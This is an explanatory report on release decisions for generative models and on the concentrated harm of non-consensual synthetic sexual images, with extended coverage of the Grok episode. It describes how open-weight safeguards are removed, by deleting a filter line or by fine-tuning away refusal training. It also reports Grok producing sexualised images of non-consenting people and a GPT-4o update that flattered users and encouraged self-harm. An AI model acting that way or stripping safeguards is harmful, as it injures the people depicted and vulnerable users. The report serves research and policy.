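# Weighing concentrated harms to specific groups in decisions to release generative models

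## Release decisions and the people they affect

A generative model produces new text, images, sound or video after training on large collections of existing material. Its developer, usually a company, makes a release decision about who may use it, in what form and with which safeguards. That decision affects people who will never use the model as well as those who will. For example, anyone can upload a photograph of a classmate, colleague or former partner to certain image models and get back a picture of that person undressed. The victims are disproportionately women and girls, as Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian describe in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). How a release policy should weigh the victims' losses against everyone else's gains is partly an ethical question, but it also depends on what options the developer has.

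### Forms of release

A release combines a model's capabilities, the way people get access to it, and the safeguards around it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted, cloud-based, downloadable and fully open. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scale. Public debate tends to reduce these levels to open and closed.

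Most release decisions take one of four forms. A developer can withhold the model. It can stage the release, giving access to a small group first and widening it after seeing how people use the model. It can host the model on its own servers and let people use it through a website, an app or an API (a channel through which other software sends requests). Or it can publish the weights, the numbers set during training that determine the model's output. Anyone can then download the model, run it privately and alter it. "Open-weight" is a more accurate term for these models than "open source", which people often use, because most developers who publish weights keep the training data and training code private.

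A developer can still change or withdraw a hosted model after release. In April 2025, OpenAI returned GPT-4o to an earlier version after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that the company cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls open-weight releases "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open models, helped write the framework, which also describes the benefits of openness. Researchers can inspect an open-weight model, and users can adapt it to neglected languages or keep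 sensitive data on their own machines.

A developer can release the same model to different groups with different safeguards. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. It released Claude Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect risky requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and divert them to a weaker model. It released Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, with the safeguards against hacking lifted. An earlier model of the same class had gone only to such partners in April, so the release was also staged. Anthropic at one point suspended access to both models and then restored it, which a developer can do only while it hosts the model. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the same split for version 5.1.

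Who can use a released model also depends on the money and skill it requires. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) estimate that the graphics processors needed to run Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight text model, cost at least $200,000. An app with an upload button requires far less money and no skill. Ease of use increases both benefit and misuse. Often a third party makes an image model easier to use by building a simple interface for it. Solaiman and colleagues note that minors are among both the users and the victims of apps that produce sexual images in this way.

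### Safeguards, and which of them last

Developers rely on four main kinds of safeguard. In training-data filtering, the developer removes material from which the model could learn something harmful, such as pornography for an image model. Refusal training, done after the main training, uses examples and human ratings to make the model decline certain requests. Prompt and output filters are separate programs that check a request before it reaches the model and the result before it reaches the user. In abuse monitoring, the developer tracks use over time to spot patterns, suspend accounts and repair weak filters.

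OpenAI combined most of these safeguards when it released the image generator DALL-E 2 as a hosted model in April 2022. The company reported that it had filtered explicit images out of the training data, blocked explicit prompts and celebrities' names, checked the generated pictures and suspended suspicious users, according to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025). Researchers still got some explicit content out of the system, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it at scale to make sexual images of particular people.

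Publishing the weights removes much of this protection. A filter is separate code that anyone with a copy of the model can delete. Users of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that its developer released openly in 2022, could disable its filter by changing one line. The developer also can't monitor use, because requests no longer pass through its servers. Refusal training remains in the published weights, but users can undo it by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on their own examples. Casper and colleagues find that even methods designed to resist such tampering have withstood only several hundred fine-tuning steps, each a small update to the weights, when independent teams attacked them.

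Data filtering lasts better, because the user then has to teach the model something it never learned. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful examples from the training data can be ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as defences added afterwards. Filtering makes misuse harder but does not guarantee against it. Some models have resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning, but Casper and colleagues observe that an attack of that length may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The attacker also needs suitable training material, which may be a real obstacle for dangerous biology, the subject of much of this research, but is hardly one for sexual images of adults.

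Image models can also combine features that never appeared together in their training data. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trained image generators on pictures of blond people and, separately, on pictures of people in eyeglasses. The generators then produced blond people in eyeglasses, although no training picture had shown both. A model that has learned from innocent photographs of children and from adult pornography may be able to combine those as well. So a developer can remove every illegal picture from the data and still end up with a model that can make new ones. Developers can remove the adult material too, but it is difficult to check whether that has worked, because in the United States it is illegal to generate sexual images of children even as a test. Developers either try harmless stand-ins or avoid the test.

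Hosting a model makes the full set of safeguards possible, but the developer still has to put them in place. xAI's chatbot Grok was a hosted system when users had it produce thousands of sexualised images of women and girls around the turn of 2026.

### Names for the harm

The terms are unsettled and overlap. *Image-based sexual abuse*, the broadest, means creating or sharing sexual images of a person without consent, or threatening to do so, whether the images are real or synthetic. *Non-consensual synthetic intimate imagery* (NSII) covers only AI-generated sexualised depictions of a real person, made or shared without their consent. *Child sexual abuse material* (CSAM) includes wholly or partly synthetic material. A synthetic nude of a real schoolgirl is therefore both NSII and CSAM, while a synthetic sexual image of a child who does not exist is only CSAM because it does not depict a real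 person.

*Nudification tools* are apps, websites and other services that turn an ordinary photograph of a clothed person into a naked or sexualised one, usually within minutes. Their operators seldom disclose which model they use, so it is often impossible to trace an image to a developer's release decision. A Minnesota law of May 2026 forbids anyone who controls such a service from letting users nudify images with it, but Ding and colleagues read the law as not covering the underlying models.

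Other labels include NCII (non-consensual intimate imagery), AIG-NCII (the AI-generated kind), and SNEACI ("synthetic non-consensual explicit AI-created imagery"). Writers also differ on what these labels cover. Ding and colleagues include threats in AIG-NCII, whereas some authors use NCII only for the making of the images. The press often writes "deepfake pornography", a phrase that activists reject because "pornography" falsely implies consent.

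The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024, up from 4,700 in 2023. Kamachee and colleagues explain that these reports cover grooming guides and nudification apps as well as synthetic abuse images, so the increase does not measure growth in the number of images, let alone victims.

### A small gain to many and a grave loss to a few

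A simple case is a developer deciding whether to release a model that edits photographs. If the developer releases it, millions of people will restore old family pictures or see how a room would look in another colour. Each of them gains something, though most would lose little if they had to use an older tool. Some users will make sexual images of women they know. Each of those women may suffer serious harm, and she may gain nothing from the model.

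A harm that affects a small share of people can still have many victims. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, cited by Bengio and colleagues, 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. At that rate, a country of 50 million people would have over a million victims. Bengio and colleagues also warn that there is limited systematic data on how common and severe such harms are, so the figure gives an order of magnitude at best.

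A developer might sum up the effects of a release in one total for benefits and one for harms, but these totals hide how the harm is distributed. Suppose a model gives ten million users one unit of benefit each. It might also do one unit of harm to each of a million people, through irritating mistakes, or 1,000 units of harm to each of 1,000 people, through sexual images. Both cases total ten million units of benefit and one million of harm. Yet in the first case nobody suffers more than a nuisance, and many of those who do are probably users who also benefit. In the second, 1,000 people bear all the harm. The totals would be the same even if all 1,000 were women, or if they all went to the same few schools.

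Measuring both harms in the same units also hides a judgement that enough small harms can outweigh a severe one. If one victim's loss is set at 1,000 nuisances, sparing 1,001 people a nuisance would more than make up for it. Someone who rejects that conclusion is objecting to the common scale, so better data would not resolve the disagreement.

Averages also hide how unevenly a model's benefits are distributed. Anthropic reported that the safeguards on Fable 5 trigger in under 5% of sessions, but also that most requests about biology and chemistry would go to the weaker model for now. A biologist would therefore run into the safeguards repeatedly, while someone drafting letters almost never would.

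When a developer looks beyond the totals, some of the questions it needs to answer are factual. How badly does a fake picture harm a victim? Who bears the harm, and is it worse when the victims come mostly from one group? What do other people gain from the release, and how much of that gain would they keep under stricter safeguards? Evidence can largely answer these questions, although the second includes a moral question.

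Whether many small benefits can add up to outweigh a grave loss is entirely a moral question, and risk makes it harder. Before the release, nobody can name the victims. Each woman faces only some chance of becoming a victim and may expect to benefit from the model herself, but the developer can be almost certain that somebody will be a victim. The decision depends partly on whether the developer considers each woman's prospects before the release or the loss to whoever becomes a victim.

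The user, not the developer, makes the image. People disagree about how much this reduces the developer's responsibility, especially when the developer could foresee the misuse. Holding a model back, or releasing it with heavier safeguards, may also protect nobody if abusers switch to another model whose weights are already in circulation.

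## What victims of synthetic sexual images lose

Most research on victims of image-based sexual abuse concerns real photographs and videos that someone took, stole or shared without consent. Studies of people depicted in synthetic images are few and small, so anyone judging how badly a nudified picture harms the woman in it has to start with what victims of real images report and then ask whether the same is true of fakes.

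### How many victims report harm

The broadest evidence comes from a mid-2023 survey of 16,693 adults in ten countries. In *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization*, Umbach, Henry and Beard (2025) asked respondents whether, since they turned 18, anyone had photographed or filmed them nude without permission, digitally altered a picture of them to make it sexual, stolen an intimate image of them, threatened to share one, or shared one. A polling firm chose the samples to match each country's population by age, gender and region.

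Overall, 22.6% reported at least one of these experiences. The rate ranged from 13.6% in Poland to 29.8% in Mexico, and was 24.2% in the United States. Threats were the most common type (14.5%), followed by photographing or filming (14.2%), sharing (12.3%), theft (9.7%) and digital alteration (8.0%). The figure for digital alteration covers any kind of photo editing, which probably explains why it is so much higher than the 2.2% already mentioned for AI-generated images, from *Attitudes Towards and Knowledge of Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery in 10 Countries* (Henry, Beard and Berryessa, 2024).

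Men and women reported abuse at almost the same rate overall (22.7% and 22.3%), but the difference varied by country. In South Korea, 24.0% of women and 13.6% of men reported abuse, while in Belgium men reported more abuse than women. Men were also more likely to say that someone had altered an image of them (9.4% against 6.6%), although studies of the synthetic images themselves find that most show women. Umbach and colleagues suggest that women may be less likely to find out about altered images of themselves, for example when men share the images with each other.

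Among victims, 61.4% reported at least one harm from their most significant experience, and 33.4% said it had damaged their mental health. Women and men differed more in the consequences they reported than in their rates of victimization. Women were 1.69 times as likely as men to report damage to their mental health, 1.55 times as likely to report damage to an intimate relationship, and twice as likely to say the perpetrator had abused them in other ways. Men were more likely to say they were fine with the experience or found it funny or flattering.

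Some victims of both sexes reported no harm. The questionnaire had no box for "no impact", so people wrote it in under "other". Of the 274 "other" answers that the researchers coded, 74% described no effect. A common reason was that the image had never circulated.

Other accounts are much starker. According to *The Sociotechnical Stack* (2024), almost all victims suffer severe anxiety and depression, and about half seriously consider suicide. These figures are hard to reconcile with the survey by Umbach and colleagues, in which only a third of victims reported any damage to their mental health, unless the two sources describe different people. The survey counted everyone who had any of the five experiences, including those who were little affected. People who contact a support group or answer a researcher's advertisement have probably suffered more than the average victim. The survey is better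 evidence of how many victims are harmed, but it did not measure how severe each harm was.

### What severe harm is like

Interviews give more evidence of severity. For *'It's Torture for the Soul'* (2020), McGlynn, Johnson and colleagues interviewed 75 victims in 2017 and 2018, 25 each in the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand. They recruited most of them through Facebook advertisements, personal networks and support organisations. 89% were women and 68% were under 30. Because these people chose to come forward, the interviews can show how bad the harm can get but not how often it gets that bad. Just under a third had also experienced domestic abuse, so it is hard to say how much of their suffering came from the images alone.

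Many participants, though not all, described what McGlynn and colleagues call social rupture. They divided their lives into before and after the abuse, and said it had changed how they saw themselves, their bodies and other people. One woman dyed her hair and put on weight so nobody would recognise her from the videos. Another took an overdose after someone threatened to release images of her.

Much of the distress came from the abuse having no clear end. Participants knew that someone could repost an image at any time and that they could never confirm that every copy was gone. McGlynn and colleagues call this "constancy", and they call the dread that goes with it "existential threat". One man checked his phone so compulsively that his work suffered. Others searched pornography sites for images of themselves, or studied new acquaintances for signs that they had seen the pictures. A threat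 to publish can have this effect even if the perpetrator never carries it out.

Some participants feared for their physical safety. One said the images put her at greater risk of so-called honour-based violence. Another began to dress herself and her daughters in extra layers in public to deter harassment. McGlynn and colleagues describe such precautions as a loss of liberty, because women gave up things they would otherwise have done.

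Many also cut off friends and family, sometimes after being blamed for the abuse, and closed their social media accounts or used them far less. They could lose companionship, contacts and a way to speak publicly as a result.

Lost work and schooling are less well documented. Victims and researchers mention disrupted studies and careers, but mostly as examples, without saying how much income or education was lost. It is also uncertain how long the other harms last. McGlynn and colleagues spoke to people at one point in their lives, and few researchers have followed victims for years afterwards. The woman whose words gave the article its title also said that she was rebuilding herself, so even devastating harm need not be permanent. In *The Harms of Image-Based Sexual Abuse*, Rackley, Gavey and colleagues found that the abuse had little impact on some people's lives, while others described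 the same rupture.

### Victims of synthetic images

Very few of the 75 participants had been the subject of altered images. Le and Döring (2026) studied synthetic images specifically in *Perspectives on Non-consensual Deepfake Pornography*. They collected 134 posts about specific cases from Reddit, a discussion site, written between 2017 and 2025 by victims, perpetrators and bystanders. Perpetrators often chose people they knew. Victims and bystanders both described distress, and the reported harms were emotional, psychological and relational. Some commenters offered support, while others played down the harm or were more interested in the technology.

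The harm can reach people who do not appear in the picture. Le and Döring cite earlier accounts by women who discovered that their partners had made sexual deepfakes of people in their social circle. Such a woman may lose trust in her partner and have to decide whether to tell the person depicted.

The study shows that synthetic images can cause the same kinds of harm as real ones, but it is weak evidence of how often they do. Le and Döring could not verify the posts, and people choose whether to write about such experiences. They selected seven discussions for a close reading of what people went through, and victims had started only two of them.

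School-age victims are nearly absent from this research, although Bengio and colleagues note that schools have reported pupils using nudification apps on classmates, most of them girls. The ten-country survey asked only about events after the age of 18, and McGlynn and colleagues interviewed only adults. A small study that Bengio and colleagues cite recorded growing concern among 17 educators in the United States but did not measure what happened to pupils. There is reason to expect serious harm, since a pupil may have to sit in class every day with the person who made the picture and those who have seen it. Researchers do not yet know how often such pupils change schools, fall behind or recover.

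The way people make synthetic images also affects how far they spread. With a nudification app, the user makes the picture in private and then decides whether to post it. On the social network X, users could ask Grok for an image in a public thread, where it posted the result. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) examined about 50,000 such conversations from February and March 2026 and found that roughly 3% had produced NSII. Private individuals made up 22.7% of the targets. Many requests were for tighter or more revealing clothes, not full nudity. The study examined the images, not the people in them, so it remains unclear how the harm of a fake bikini picture compares with that of a fake nude.

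### The labour of getting images removed

A victim who finds an image of herself online has to get it taken down, and this work is itself a harm. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, tested how X responded to removal requests. To avoid using real victims' pictures, they generated nude images of five fictional women and checked that none of the faces matched a real person. They posted the images 50 times from ten new accounts, then reported 25 posts under X's policy against non-consensual nudity and 25 as breaches of copyright under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that obliges platforms to act on valid complaints.

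X removed all 25 images in the copyright group within 25 hours, after 20 hours on average. It removed none of the 25 in the nudity group during the three-week study. It also temporarily suspended the five accounts in the copyright group and took no action against the five in the nudity group. The experiment covered only one platform, and the posts had a median of seven views. X might have reacted differently to an image that was spreading fast. Still, the pictures were the same in both groups and the difference in removals was total, so the legal duty probably explains it.

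Copyright is a poor remedy for most victims of synthetic images. The person who takes a photograph normally owns the copyright, so a victim can claim it for a selfie but not for a picture that someone else took. A victim whose classmate nudifies her yearbook photograph made neither the original nor the fake. A copyright complaint on X requires a full name and street address, which X passes on to the person who posted the image, so a victim may have to tell her abuser where she lives. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Law of One's Own*, consider the DMCA ineffective for intimate images because its purpose is to protect copyright holders.

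Since May 19, 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act has required platforms in the United States to remove non-consensual intimate images, including synthetic ones, within 48 hours of a valid report and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. Reports of abuse now have some of the legal force that only copyright reports had in the audit. An image can still spread before the deadline, because attention to online content tends to peak within about 30 hours. Before the law took effect, dominant platforms tended to leave a reported image visible while they checked the report, according to Applied Social Media Lab's *Mapping the Burden* (2026).

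The law also leaves most of the work to victims. In *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*, Hindi (2026) quotes Li, the audit's lead author, as saying that victims still have to search for the images, document them, report them and start again when a picture reappears elsewhere.

*Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* (Li, Kennon and colleagues, 2025) describes what reporting abuse to platforms involves, based on interviews conducted between April and August 2025 with 13 victims in the United States, five of whom were minors when the abuse happened. One participant's nude photographs had been stolen in a data breach and posted alongside identifying details. To report them, the participant had to find the pictures on the site, take screenshots and submit those, then repeat the process five more times when reports failed or the pictures came back. Another participant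 deleted abusive messages because she could not bear to see them, then found that the platform required them as evidence.

Two of the 13 were still reporting images when interviewed. Among those who had stopped and could say how long it took, reporting had lasted from several hours to two or three years. The images were not necessarily gone when participants stopped, since some avoided looking for new copies. The researchers recruited people who had at least begun to report, so their sample leaves out victims who gave up earlier or told nobody. In the ten-country survey, 30.9% of victims had told no one.

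### Whether a fake image harms less than a real one

One can reasonably argue that a fake image harms its victim less than a real one. A real intimate photograph reveals something private, and often a former partner betrayed the victim's trust by sharing it. A fake reveals nothing about her body or sexual life, and she can truthfully say it is not her. If most viewers know such pictures are easy to make, they may not believe what they see.

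Much of the harm victims describe does not depend on viewers believing the image is real, although this argument assumes that most of it does. Classmates who all know a picture is fake can still pass it round and laugh at it, and the girl in it still has to face people who have seen her presented as a sexual object. She also has to try to get the picture removed, and she fears that it will return. Denial may not help much with a stranger or an employer who finds the image without any explanation. Synthetic images are also harder to guard against than leaked photographs, because a person can choose never to take an intimate photograph but can hardly avoid having her face photographed.

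Evidence comparing fake images with real ones is limited, but it gives little support for treating fakes as much less harmful. *Violation of my body* (Brigham and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 315 people in the United States about imagined deepfakes of themselves. Respondents strongly opposed creating such content and opposed sharing it even more, especially if it showed a sexual act. Some were more tolerant of people seeking it out. The survey did not compare deepfakes with real images, but Brigham and colleagues cite work by Kugler and Pace in which labelling a sexual deepfake as fake did not reduce how harmful people judged it to be. These are judgements about hypothetical cases, mostly by people who are not victims, and people are often poor at predicting how they would feel.

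McGlynn and colleagues found that the form of the abuse did not determine how much harm their participants suffered, but so few of the 75 cases involved altered images that this is weak evidence about fakes. A proper test would compare victims of real and synthetic images that had spread equally far, and measure how they fared over time. Until someone does that, it is safer to assume that a convincing fake can do harm comparable to that of a real image. How far an image spreads, and among whom, may matter more than whether it is real. One participant interviewed by Li and colleagues felt deeply exposed when an impersonator showed her own community a picture of her in leggings, which she would have been happy for people outside that community to see.

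### Images the victim never learns of

Many synthetic images may never leave the user's device. Suppose a man nudifies a photograph of a colleague, looks at the result and shows it to nobody. Whether he has harmed her depends on what counts as harm.

On a mental-state account, an event harms someone only if it makes her experience worse. The image has not affected the colleague's experience, so on this account it has not harmed her. It could still harm her without her learning of it, for instance if he begins to treat her with contempt, or if an employer sees it and rejects her without saying why. It also puts her at risk, because the file may leak.

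On a desire account, an event harms someone if it frustrates something she wants for her own life, whether or not she finds out. Most people seem to have the relevant desire. Brigham and colleagues asked respondents to assume they would never learn of the video, and still found strong opposition. A sceptic can reply that the respondents may have been condemning the act as wrong without thinking it would make their own lives worse. The desire account also implies, awkwardly, that people who do not mind suffer little or no harm. A Dutch woman in the ten-country survey, for example, knew that a man had kept footage of her but did not consider it a problem because he had never released it.

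An objective account avoids that result because it treats control over one's own sexual image as part of a good life, regardless of what a person feels or wants. On this account, the man harms his colleague as soon as he makes the picture. Critics object that such accounts imply that people who feel unharmed are mistaken about their own lives.

McGlynn and colleagues avoid part of this dispute by separating the wrong from the harm. In their view, making or sharing such an image without consent violates a person's dignity, privacy and sexual autonomy, whatever the consequences. One can accept that and still hold that an image nobody else sees does no further damage. On the mental-state account, a developer should count the images that victims discover or that change how others treat them. On the objective account, or if wrongs count as well as harms, the developer should count every image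 the model produces of someone who did not consent. Surveys of victims cannot supply this second number, because some victims do not know the images exist.

### Putting a number on the harm

None of these researchers estimates victims' losses in money or in a common unit of health. The closest available dollar figure is the civil penalty under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Hindi gives as $53,088 per violation. Platforms pay it for failing to remove an image, and it is not an estimate of the victim's loss.

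Health economists often use the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, in which a year in full health counts as one and a year in poor health as a fraction. An estimate for image-based abuse would need to know how many victims become unwell, how badly and for how long. Umbach and colleagues address only the first, finding that a third of victims report damage to their mental health. Severity and duration would have to be guessed, and the estimate depends heavily on those guesses. If depression reduces the value of each year by a tenth and lasts one year, a victim loses 0.1 of a QALY. If it reduces the value by three tenths and lasts ten years, she loses three QALYs, thirty times as much. Both sets of numbers are invented, but existing research cannot rule out either.

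The evidence on severity comes mainly from volunteers, who may have suffered more than most victims, and the representative survey misses people who do not know that they are victims. Nearly all the figures combine real and synthetic images, so an analyst would have to decide how far they apply to synthetic ones.

Some of these losses are easier to quantify than others. An economist could multiply the hours a victim spends on removal by an hourly wage, but that would value searching for naked pictures of oneself the same as ordinary office work. Lost earnings could be measured if someone collected the data. An estimate in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) would capture depression, but much of what victims describe, such as avoiding public places or leaving social media, is not an illness. The estimate would also miss the wrong done to a woman who never finds out about the images. A developer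 relying on such an estimate would need to publish the severity and duration it assumed, because those two numbers would largely determine the result.

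## When a harm is concentrated on a group

Campaigners and regulators often describe sexual deepfakes as a harm "concentrated" on women and girls. The word can mean at least three things: each victim loses a great deal, most victims belong to one group, or someone can identify the victims before the harm happens. A harm can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others, and what a developer can do about it depends on which ones it fits.

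### Three meanings of "concentrated"

The table applies the three descriptions to several harms that generative models can cause or make worse. The last two rows are hypothetical.

| Harm | Large loss for each victim? | Victims mostly from one group? | Could someone name them beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudified pictures of private women | Often | Yes | No |
| Nudified pictures of film stars | Often | Yes | Many of them |
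| Voice-cloning fraud against older people | Sometimes | Depends on whom callers choose | No |
| Illustrators' lost commissions | From one job to a whole career | Yes, an occupation | Many of them |
| Chatbot harm to teenagers | Rarely, but then very large | Yes, an age group | No |
| Bad advice on which wild mushrooms are safe | Yes | No | No |
| Speech recognition that mishears one accent | No | Yes | No |

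In voice-cloning fraud, a caller uses a short recording to imitate a relative's voice and urgently asks for money. Calling this a harm to older people combines two ideas. Callers may target older people more often, or older people may lose more when the fraud works, because they have savings to lose and little time to earn them back. If callers choose targets at random, victims come from every age group even if older people lose the most, and warnings aimed only at older people would miss most victims.

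Illustrators who stand to lose work to an image generator are easy to find, because a professional directory would list many of them. The developer can also see which artists' names users type when they want an imitation, and it could block those names or ask the artists for permission and pay them. But a harm can fall on one group without wronging anyone. An illustrator who loses customers to a cheaper competitor is worse off, but nobody is entitled to keep customers. If the developer trained on her pictures without permission, she would have a separate complaint, even if she lost no work.

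Most teenagers who use chatbots come to no serious harm, but some families blame a chatbot for their child's suicide. Nobody can say beforehand which teenagers are in danger, but because the teenager is the user, the developer can estimate ages and change how the chatbot behaves with minors. By contrast, a woman whose colleague nudifies her photograph may have no account with the developer, and so no setting she could use to protect herself.

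The term "concentrated harm" is most useful for a harm that is grave for each victim and falls far more often on one identifiable group than on others. Nudified pictures of women fit that definition whether the woman is a film star or a neighbour. Knowing the victims' names in advance mainly affects which safeguards are possible, because a developer can block a list of film stars' names but has no such list of neighbours.

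### The Grok episode

The best-documented large-scale case of such a harm involves xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the chatbot Grok and owns the social network X. xAI therefore controlled the model, its safeguards and the site where the pictures appeared.

In 2025 xAI launched Grok Imagine, an image generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content. The trouble grew in late December, when Grok began granting large numbers of requests to alter pictures that other people had posted, as *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (Chan, 2026) describes. On December 31 Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine, according to the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*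 (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

Users could get the images simply by asking. For *Grok Unleashed* (2026), Bouchaud collected 20,000 of them for AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, and looked at some of the requests behind them. Teenagers had posted pictures of themselves with harmless requests, such as to be shown as a ballerina. Other users then replied, asking Grok to show the same girl in a tiny bikini or a sexual pose, and Grok generated the images.

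X first limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers, on January 8 or 9 depending on the report. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (AI Forensics, 2026) found that subscribers made 22% of the images before that change and virtually all of them afterwards. In mid-January, X announced that nobody could use the account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. Grok's own website and app stayed open, and people kept using them to make more explicit material than had appeared on X.

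The companies put the responsibility on users. Musk wrote that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. X declared "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. When journalists asked xAI for comment, it replied "Legacy Media Lies".

Nine Reuters reporters then tested Grok with clothed photographs of themselves and each other, the Irish Examiner reported in *Grok still produces sexualized images*. They told it that the people shown had not consented, and in some cases that they were shy or had survived abuse. Grok produced sexualised pictures in response to 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 at the end of the month. The requests were few and differed between the two rounds, so the lower rate may not reflect any improvement by xAI. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly the same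 requests, which is good evidence that a developer of a hosted model could have blocked them at the time.

Other checks found that the problem continued for months. NBC News found dozens of such images posted publicly on X over a month in the spring, according to NewsX's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Under Fire*. Social Media Today reported that WIRED looked through hundreds of public links to Grok's website in June and found that dozens led to sexualised images or videos, some made without the subject's consent. xAI removed the material WIRED found. The journalists were looking for examples, so neither check measured how common the abuse was.

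Safeguards designed around the main group of victims can miss a minority who may each be harmed just as badly. A reporter at The Verge uploaded photographs of himself and found that Grok still readily undressed men, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*.

Regulators are still investigating the case. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation of X on January 12 and narrowed it in October to X's duties on illegal content (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). The European Commission's investigation was also unresolved when the EU's ban on nudification tools took effect in December. According to Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), none of the three annual risk reports X had published under EU law assessed Grok. One of them rated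 the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item".

### What the counts of Grok images measured

The most quoted figure is three million sexualised images. It comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, which drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made on X in 11 days from December 29. Using an AI tool, CCDH classed 12,995 of the sampled images as sexualised, including 101 that appeared to show children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Each sampled image represents about 231 in the full set, which gives an estimated 3,002,712 sexualised images, including 23,338 that appear to show children.

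Such exact totals are more precise than a sample allows. If the sample was random and the classification correct, the true total is probably within about 30,000 of three million. The estimate for children is based on only 101 pictures and could reasonably be from 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle writes of "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse material, which presents the middle of that range as a minimum.

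CCDH's definition of a sexualized image matters more than its sampling. It counted any photorealistic picture of a person in a sexual position or situation, in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, or with sexual fluids, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains. A picture of a nonexistent woman in a swimsuit would count, as would the one of Musk in a bikini. CCDH did not examine the requests, so it could not separate altered photographs of real people from pictures that users had made from text alone. An AI-written summary on the OECD's incident monitor, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), describes all three million as non-consensual, although CCDH did not measure consent.

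Conger and colleagues concluded that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images Grok had posted, or 1.8 million, showed women in a sexualised way. They ran two AI models, one to find women and one to find sexual content, over 525,000 images from the first week of January and checked a selection by hand. Their figure is lower than CCDH's three million largely because it leaves out men and children. CCDH's estimate for women was almost two million, according to The Independent, so the two counts for women roughly agree. That agreement matters because CCDH is a campaigning organisation and Musk has sued it over earlier research on X, though a court dismissed the suit.

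The study by Fontana and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, used a much narrower definition. A conversation counted as NSII only if the user had explicitly asked for intimate imagery of a real person and Grok had complied. An AI model screened 50,041 conversations in which Grok had produced an image, and it flagged 2,643. One researcher checked every flagged conversation and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture and so may have consented. Without those cases, the share is 2.94%.

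Comparing CCDH's 65% with this 3% does not show what share of abusive images X's restrictions stopped, because CCDH counted images and the Delft researchers counted conversations. The 65% also includes images that the 3% excludes, such as a picture of an invented woman in a bikini. The 3% may miss many real victims, because the researchers could not retrieve some deleted images and saw nothing that people made privately. All their data come from after the restrictions, so they have no earlier rate of their own for comparison.

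AI Forensics found that around half of the images in its late December sample showed people in minimal clothing, such as underwear or bikinis. By January 13 and 14, the share under the same definition was below 10%. The total number of images also fell after X began charging. This is fairly good evidence that Grok's account produced far fewer sexualised pictures on X, though some users may have moved to Grok's website or app.

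None of these counts measures how many different people Grok sexualised without their consent, which is the number that matters most for a release decision. The same person can appear many times. In the Delft data, the singer Billie Eilish and the actor Sydney Sweeney were each targets in 28 conversations. The study's figure of 22.7% for private individuals is also unreliable, because the AI model that sorted targets into celebrities, private individuals and other roles was right only 52% of the time when the researchers checked it. The model was 99.5% accurate at judging whether a target looked feminine or masculine.

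The requests also came disproportionately from a few users. Fontana and colleagues traced the 1,526 cases to 839 users, and the nine most active accounted for a fifth of the cases. A company that hosts its model can suspend nine accounts, which would have prevented some of the abuse. But most of the 839 users appeared only once, so a developer that waits for users to reoffend before acting would miss most of them.

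### How much more often a group is harmed

The share of victims who belong to a group does not show how much greater the group's risk is, because that also depends on how large the group is. If 80% of victims are women in a population that is 80% women, women face no extra risk. Relative risk corrects for this by dividing the rate of harm inside the group by the rate outside it. If *s* is the group's share of victims and *p* its share of everyone who could have become a victim, then

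relative risk = (*s* ÷ *p*) ÷ ((1 − *s*) ÷ (1 − *p*)).

In the Delft data, 80.9% of target entries were feminine-presenting and 19.1% masculine-presenting. If women were half of the people users could have targeted, the relative risk is 0.809 ÷ 0.191, or about 4.2. If women were only 40%, it is about 6.4. The right population is hard to define, since it might be everyone with a photograph online or only people who post on X. Because the researchers counted entries and not distinct people, the result is also closer to a ratio of images than of victims.

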